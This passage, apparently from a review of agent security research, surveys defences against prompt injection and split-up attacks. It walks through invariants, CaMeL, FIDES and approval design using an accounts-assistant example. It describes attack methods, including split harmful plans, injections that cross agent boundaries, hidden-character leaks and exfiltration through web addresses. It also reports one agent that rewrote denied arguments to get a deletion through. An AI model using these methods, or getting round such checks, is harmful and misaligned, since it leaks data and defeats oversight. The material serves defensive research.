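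Their claim can be proved under a stricter definition. Suppose that each subtask of a harmful three-step plan also appears, word for word, in some acceptable plan, and that the checker sees nothing but the subtask. If the checker blocks subtask i with probability b_i, it also blocks the acceptable plan containing that subtask at least that often. By the union bound, it blocks the harmful plan with probability at most

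b_1 + b_2 + b_3

For the checker to stop 90% of runs of the harmful plan, at least one b_i must be 30% or more, so the checker wrongly blocks at least 30% of runs of some acceptable plan. Training cannot change this, because the checker's input lacks the information that separates the plans. The payroll leak meets the definition if the email contains only bare figures. The 14 office requests may not, because a subtask that names an outside destination already reveals something about the plan.

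Even a checker that sees the whole task cannot always predict whether an agent will do harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent does harm means predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are bounded, prediction becomes possible in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient solution is known. A rule that refuses every email after the payroll file has been opened needs no prediction, but it also refuses harmless emails.

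### Checking the plan and the set of tools

Ahad and colleagues' defence checks the plan before the first subtask runs. Fixed rules trace data through the plan and flag four things: sending data outside, fetching more than the task needs, deploying something without approval, and joining fields that could identify a person. A language model then evaluates the plan as a whole.

Together, the rules and the judge caught all 10 confirmed attacks and flagged none of the 8 harmless plans. But an attack counted as confirmed only if the judge called it unsafe, so the judge couldn't have missed one. The data-flow rules alone, which are a fairer test, caught 9 of the 10 with no false alarms, although they work by matching keywords and miss some ways of sending data out. The defence adds roughly one model call per plan and needs a complete plan before work starts, whereas the accounts assistant decides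 its next step after reading each email.

Schneider and colleagues check the set of tools instead, so they don't need to know what the agent will do. Every tool has a written policy that states, among other things, how sensitive its data may be, whether it can send data outside the organisation, and which network zones it may run in. Before a session starts, software combines the policies of all the requested tools by keeping the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. The software refuses the session if the result is contradictory, for example if one tool handles confidential data and another sends data outside the organisation.

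A further check runs during the session, using a sensitivity label that rises to match the most sensitive item the agent has read and never falls. The label extends the one-bit memory from the payroll example to four levels of sensitivity. In one demonstration, an agent read public documents, queried salary data, and then tried to upload a file to the cloud. The software blocked the upload and ended the session.

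Schneider and colleagues applied the starting check to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. The stricter and looser modes gave these results:

| Combinations of policies | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

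The looser mode drops the clearance requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send it outside. These figures measure how strict the rules are, not how well they work, because the paper includes no attack tests and doesn't measure how many tasks agents can still finish. The rules could block many legitimate tasks. In both modes, the email policy conflicts with all 15 others, so an accounts assistant that reads files and sends email couldn't start a session. The starting check also ignores order, so it blocks the harmless sequence of emailing first and reading afterwards.

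Schneider and colleagues argue that an organisation can notice and correct a wrongful block but can't undo a leak. They suggest refining policies that are too coarse and breaking long workflows into smaller sessions. Because the running label belongs to a session, any data passed between sessions would need its own label.

### Recording where data and permissions came from

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual pieces of data, which allows finer decisions than a label on the whole session. The software runs where the agent's tool calls are dispatched and makes its decisions without using a language model. It makes two separate checks on each call.

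- Who authorised it? Permission comes only from the operator's settings or from a genuine approval in the host software. An approval covers one exact set of arguments, expires (after 30 minutes by default), and allows a limited number of uses. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has already approved something has no effect.
- Where did its data come from? AGATE stores fingerprints of short stretches of the text the agent reads, 12 characters long. When a call would cross a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints.

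For the accounts assistant, permission to send email would not include permission to send text that matches the payroll file.

The paper describes 153 attack chains, which is the number its authors ran, not the number stopped. The most direct evidence comes from 12 scenarios with business tools such as refunds and mailbox maintenance. The agent made the call in question in 2 of the 12 on a platform where AGATE could block calls, and in all 12 on a platform where AGATE could only record them. The platforms also differed in other ways, including the instructions that reached the agent, so the gap doesn't measure AGATE's effect.

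One of the two calls that went ahead was legitimate. In the other scenario, AGATE denied a request to delete mail permanently, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and the request went through to a simulated tool. Rewriting, translating or summarising text can break the match with its source. In the payroll example, an assistant that emailed the average salary instead of the full list would leak information without copying any of the list.

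Matching text also blocks legitimate work, since many office tasks consist of copying text from one place to another. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios included at least one denial, and five of the eight denials came from legitimate reuse of content. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these tasks failed as a result, or how much delay the checks add.

They say a defence against split-up attacks should have a property they call decomposition invariance, meaning that it reaches the same verdict however an attacker divides a harmful effect into steps. They treat this as a research goal, and their experiments don't establish it for AGATE.

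### Conditioning the model on the whole trajectory

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, a method that changes how the model chooses its actions. It builds on the observation that a model may refuse a harmful task when the aim is stated plainly, yet carry out the same task when it is split into pieces.

1. For each training task, the developers show the model the harmful aim in one plain statement and keep a response in which it safely stops.
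2. They train a small add-on to the same model to read the split-up version of the task and compress it into eight vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model can process like words.
3. They adjust the add-on until the unchanged model, given the conversation and these vectors, produces the safe response.
4. In use, the add-on rereads the whole trajectory before every action and supplies new vectors.

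In tests on three open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, attacks split over several turns succeeded 48% to 66% of the time without a defence and 0% to 7.9% with ReDiR. The 365 test tasks included the 55 used for training, all of which involved files. On the 295 tasks with other kinds of tool, such as databases and shopping sites, attacks succeeded at most 6.8% of the time with ReDiR. ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, although the sample is small enough that the true refusal rate could be as high as 5.8%. It made each action take 16% to 24% longer.

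Protection was much weaker against indirect prompt injection. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell only from 20.7% to 13.1% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 17.1% to 11.8% on Ministral-3-8B. MAGE, a competing defence that keeps a separate safety memory and has another model judge each action, let through between 20% and 34% of split-up attacks but at most 1.2% of the AgentDojo attacks. It also lowered the share of useful work that the agents completed, from 83.5% to 69.1% on Qwen.

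Dai and colleagues tried one attack designed with ReDiR in mind, which put up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one to dilute the evidence. The attack's success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10% on 30 tasks. An attacker who searched for wording that misleads the add-on might do better, as attackers have against many published injection defences. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a closed model can't add it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) also uses internal states, but to score trajectories for a separate monitor, which leaves the agent's own model unchanged.

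An attacker can also split a task across several trajectories. Kothamasu and colleagues discuss a proposal to store each user's recent requests and check them together. They point out that an attacker could open several accounts, or give different subtasks to different companies' models, so that no provider holds the whole sequence.

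## Rules enforced outside the model that hold at every step

A firm controls the software that makes its payments and sends its email, even when no AI provider can see an attacker's whole sequence of requests. If that software refuses to pay any account that isn't on the firm's list of suppliers, it will do so regardless of what led the assistant to request the payment or how many emails the assistant had read by then.

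### Invariants and induction

An invariant is a property that holds at the start of a task and that every step preserves. Proving these two conditions shows that the property always holds. One example is the owner's rule against sending email after opening the payroll file, which software outside the model enforces with a single bit that records whether the file has been opened.

- At the start, the assistant has sent nothing, so the rule holds.
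- Suppose the rule has held for n steps. If the next call isn't an email, it can't break the rule. If it is an email and the bit is set, the software refuses it. If the bit is clear, the assistant hasn't opened the file, so the rule allows the email.

The rule therefore holds after n + 1 steps whenever it holds after n, so by induction it holds after any number of steps. The proof covers every call the model could request, so the attacker's wording and the contents of the context don't matter. Here p is zero, so the union bound np stays at zero instead of growing with each added step.

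This assumes that every email passes through the software, that the model can't reset the bit, and that the code is correct. Every step runs the same code, so the chance that it contains a bug doesn't grow with the number of steps, as the chance of a model error does. If there is a 1% chance that the check contains a bug an attacker could use, the rule fails with probability at most 1%, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. A longer task only gives the attacker more time to find an existing bug.

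Computer hardware has long relied on rules like this. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run its contents as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a version of this feature that works only with some probability. An access check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets an attacker succeed with the other 1%. The researchers think that provable defences built on such mechanisms may be impossible.

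Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a rule of the payroll type for agents. When the agent first reads untrusted content, software permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. On finite runs, the agent then has no leak that the reference agent lacks, whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that every injection asks for just one tool call and that the points at which the model obeys are fixed before the run begins. This rule would be too strict for the accounts assistant, which could pay nobody after opening its first supplier email. Other designs let an agent keep working with outside content but limit what that content can change.

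### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. They share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
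| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model calls the tools but handles outside text only through variable names, while a quarantined model without tools reads the text | Corrupt the value in a variable |
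| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, which software then runs | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model made before the deletion |

The first five patterns rely on the developer's software to enforce the separation and mostly assume that the user's request is honest. Context-minimisation deals with malicious requests from the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the patterns through ten case studies and describe the drawbacks qualitatively. A fixed plan restricts an email assistant little, since its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what the emails contain. A fixed plan can be unsafe for an assistant that organises files. Even if the plan includes only a search command and a move command, an injection could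 make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular applications.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with rules about data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the plan while tracking where each value came from. For the accounts assistant, the plan might be this program:

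```
for email in read_inbox(this_month):
    bill = quarantined_model("extract supplier and amount", email)
    if bill.amount == amount_on_website(bill.supplier):
        pay(bill.supplier, bill.amount)
```

If an email contains an instruction to forward the customer list, the assistant won't forward it, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email and didn't include that step. The quarantined model might obey the email, but it can only return a wrong supplier or amount. CaMeL also gives each value capabilities that record its sources and who may read it, and passes them on to everything the program computes from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these capabilities against the developer's rules. For example, a rule might block any payment to an account number that came from an email.

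*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can still determine which branch of the plan runs, so in the program above, a supplier who controls both the email and the website decides whether the assistant makes the payment. The guarantee relies on the privileged model, the tools, the interpreter and the developer's rules.

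Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it blocks nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that defences of this type reduce task completion by up to 30%.

Most failures on harmless tasks happen because the plan is fixed before the data arrives. If a tool returns something that calls for an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches already in its program. Anticipating more cases makes programs longer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface, the average plan contains 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Every branch that depends on outside data gives an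 attacker another choice to influence.

### When one protected agent calls another

Control-flow integrity for each agent doesn't guarantee it for the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked it to send a summary of the job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address.

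The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator sent the notification agent a request that included the summary. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address to its plan. Each agent followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, but the call between agents had caused untrusted text to be treated as trusted.

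Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If agents can pass the result of one tool into a request to another, and the system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, then outside text shapes an agent's plan for at least one user request. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, so tool output has to travel in the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The top agent's plan then depends only on trusted input, and so does every message it sends. By induction, the same holds for agents at every level below it, which restores the guarantee.

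They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on individual agents crossed a boundary between agents in this way.

In a separate test on multi-agent maintenance tasks, individual CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points on the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points on the strongest models.

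### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose each step as it goes, but limits its choices according to what it has read. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if the owner and the accountant may read one file, and the owner and a supplier may read another, only the owner may read a summary of both.

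The model's context also has labels, which become stricter as the context takes in more data. Before each tool call, software checks these labels against two kinds of rule.

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- A message may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read what it contains.

Reading one supplier's email would therefore stop the accounts assistant from making payments. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted text into variables, which the model passes to tools without reading. If a task depends on something in the text, the model can query a quarantined model, and a developer can restrict the answer to yes or no. A rule may then let the answer influence an action, because an attacker who controls the text controls only one bit. Over 200 emails, the attacker could still control up to 200 yes-or-no answers.

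FIDES relies on correct labels and rules, and on trustworthy user messages, models and tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues measured task completion on AgentDojo without attacks. The last column averages over all 97 tasks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 52% |
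| o1, undefended | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 81% |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 62% |

With GPT-4o, 152 injections worked on the undefended agent and none worked on FIDES. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that the attacker had not achieved anything the rules forbid.

The rules cause most of the remaining loss for the better model. With the checks turned off, FIDES on o1 completed about 78% of tasks. Banking scores suffer because many of the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as a bill that states whom to pay. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment. FIDES fails these tasks by design, and they closely resemble the accounts assistant's work.

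### Asking for approval less often

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because they require the defended agent to finish without human approval but effectively allow the undefended agent unlimited approvals. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions, so Kolluri and colleagues counted how many tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking. FIDES finished 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, finished 59.1%.

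PRUDENTIA gives the model the rules that apply and the label of its current context, so the model can account for both when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. However, a mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval, because the email can then direct every later action that requires only a trusted context.

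*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) separates the model from its tools. A gateway stores protected documents and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary of each. Only a trusted program, the executor, can send email or make payments. Each approval from a policy engine covers one exact request, including the recipient, and the executor rejects the request if anything has changed since approval. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.64%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. An attack can still succeed if the rules are so coarse that they allow an action on the wrong person or document.

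### Noninterference and joined systems

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is a stronger property than any of these systems guarantees. It requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs. A system violates it if someone who sees only the public outputs could tell apart two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. The same definition covers injection if untrusted text replaces the secrets and payments replace the public outputs.

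FIDES is designed to enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into a public output. Suppose the accounts assistant asks the bank for an overdraft whenever the payroll total exceeds the firm's balance. The request contains no salary figures, but the bank learns something about the total. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. Dongol also considers noninterference too strong for useful agents, which disclose some data by design.

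In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) define a small programming language for agents and prove that protected inputs can't change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except through whether a program finishes. The theorem, checked with the proof assistant Lean, applies to the software that actually calls the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues also found a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the second instruction never runs and the flag keeps its trusted label, although its value depends on the email. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

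Garby and colleagues prove their theorem for the whole language at once, which avoids a problem Daryl McCullough discovered in the 1980s. He showed that two systems can each satisfy a generalised form of noninterference that allows for random behaviour, yet violate it when connected. In his example, two machines exchange secret messages, and each publicly announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of secret messages. Each machine also generates secret messages at random, so a single announcement reveals nothing about secret inputs, because an extra random message could always explain it. When the machines are connected so that each receives what the other sends, both count the same exchanged messages. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", a secret input must have come from outside.

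McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds after such connections. In 1994, John McLean developed a general theory of which properties of this kind hold under which connections. Generalised noninterference holds when one system feeds another in one direction, but it can fail when the second system's outputs feed back into the first. Agents routinely create such loops because each tool result returns to the model.

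Invariants still hold when systems are connected. An invariant forbids certain runs, and connecting a system to others can only reduce the runs it can take, so it can't introduce a forbidden one. Generalised noninterference requires alternative runs to exist, so that an observer can't tell which one happened, and connecting the two machines removes those alternatives.

### Two defences with the same zero

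You can't tell from a test score whether a defence relies on an invariant or on the model's behaviour. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared two pairs of defences on an agent running DeepSeek-chat. The first pair was a gate that allows high-risk actions only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and a sandbox that restricts what an approved action may touch. The second pair was a keyword filter and a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions.

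In 360 attack runs, 33.3% succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded against the gate and sandbox or against the warning prompt and filter. With the gate and sandbox, the model requested the harmful action in 49.7% of runs, and the software blocked it every time. With the warning prompt and filter, the model still requested the harmful action in 23.3% of runs but usually left out the details needed to carry it out, so the lack of successful attacks depended on how one model reacted to one prompt. The warning prompt and filter also blocked all 20 harmless tasks, while the gate and sandbox blocked none.

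On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the results were closer:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 576) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Prompt and filter | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Gate and sandbox | 0.5% | 79.7% |

The gate's three failures were all password changes. Yin's rule checked whether a transfer's recipient was on an approved list. The code enforced this rule as written, but a password change has no recipient, so the gate let it through. The gate also blocked a legitimate payment to a new landlord because the benchmark gives the landlord the same account number as the attacker. On AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, the gate and sandbox gave no significant protection because the approved list didn't suit those tasks.

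Peters-Gill and colleagues report a similar case, in which GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks both without CaMeL and with multi-CaMeL. They warn that attacks stronger than the benchmark's might still break the undefended model. A proof supports multi-CaMeL's result, provided the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly.

### What the rules leave open

Yin's password gap shows how much depends on the rules, and rules are hard to write for agents. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions for an agent depend on the request. An agent that has to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the permissions have to change while the context already contains text from strangers. Clearing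 the context would be safe but would lose the agent's work.

A rule that correctly restricts actions may also leave their content unprotected. Under a fixed plan, an injection in a calendar entry can't redirect an email to a stranger, but it can rewrite the email's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attack in which a reply contains confidential information in invisible characters. FIDES allows some attacks that only change wording, such as one that makes the assistant recommend a particular hotel. Its rules also don't cover side channels, such as the timing of the agent's actions or the size of its network traffic.

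### The accounts assistant with three approvals

The accounts assistant had 200 exposures, each with a 0.1% failure rate, so the union bound for the month was 20%. Suppose the firm rebuilds it so that outside content can reach a payment or an outgoing message only through three approval points. The owner approves the list of payments, any changes to suppliers' bank details, and the batch of letters to suppliers. Software refuses everything that the owner hasn't approved. Every failure now requires at least one wrong approval, meaning that the owner approves something that an injection caused and the reference assistant would not have done. If each approval is wrong with probability 0.1%, the bound is

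3 × 0.001 = 0.3%

The bound no longer depends on the number of emails, so it would stay at 0.3% for 2,000 emails as long as the approvals remained equally accurate.

That condition is hard to meet because one approval may cover many decisions. If an attacker forges all 100 lines of the payment list and the owner misses a forged line 0.1% of the time, the approval could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Combining exposures into one approval helps only if the owner, or software comparing each line with the firm's records, checks the whole list to the same standard.

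The software must also block every other way for data to leave. The assistant looks up suppliers' websites, and a request to an attacker's site could carry the payroll total in the web address, so the software has to limit lookups to addresses from the firm's records. It also has to show the owner exactly what it will send, including hidden characters, and use something like SecureClaw's binding to prevent changes after that.

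The 0.1% error rate is an illustrative figure for the owner, as it was for the model. Kolluri and colleagues' evaluation assumes that a person would stop the harmful calls, so it doesn't measure how often people miss them. Showing with 95% confidence that an owner's error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 test approvals without a mistake, on requests written by someone trying to deceive the owner.

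Kolluri and colleagues describe confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to approve them without thinking. If the owner had to approve something at each of the 200 exposures, the bound would return to 20% even with an error rate of 0.1% per approval, and fatigue would probably raise that rate. With only three approvals, the owner would have more time for each but could still be wrong 5% of the time when approving a long list at the end of the month, which gives a bound of 15%.

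Changes to bank details need the most care, since a thief with access to a supplier's mailbox can send a request that looks entirely genuine. If the owner confirms each change by calling the phone number already in the firm's records, approval does not depend on how convincing the email is.
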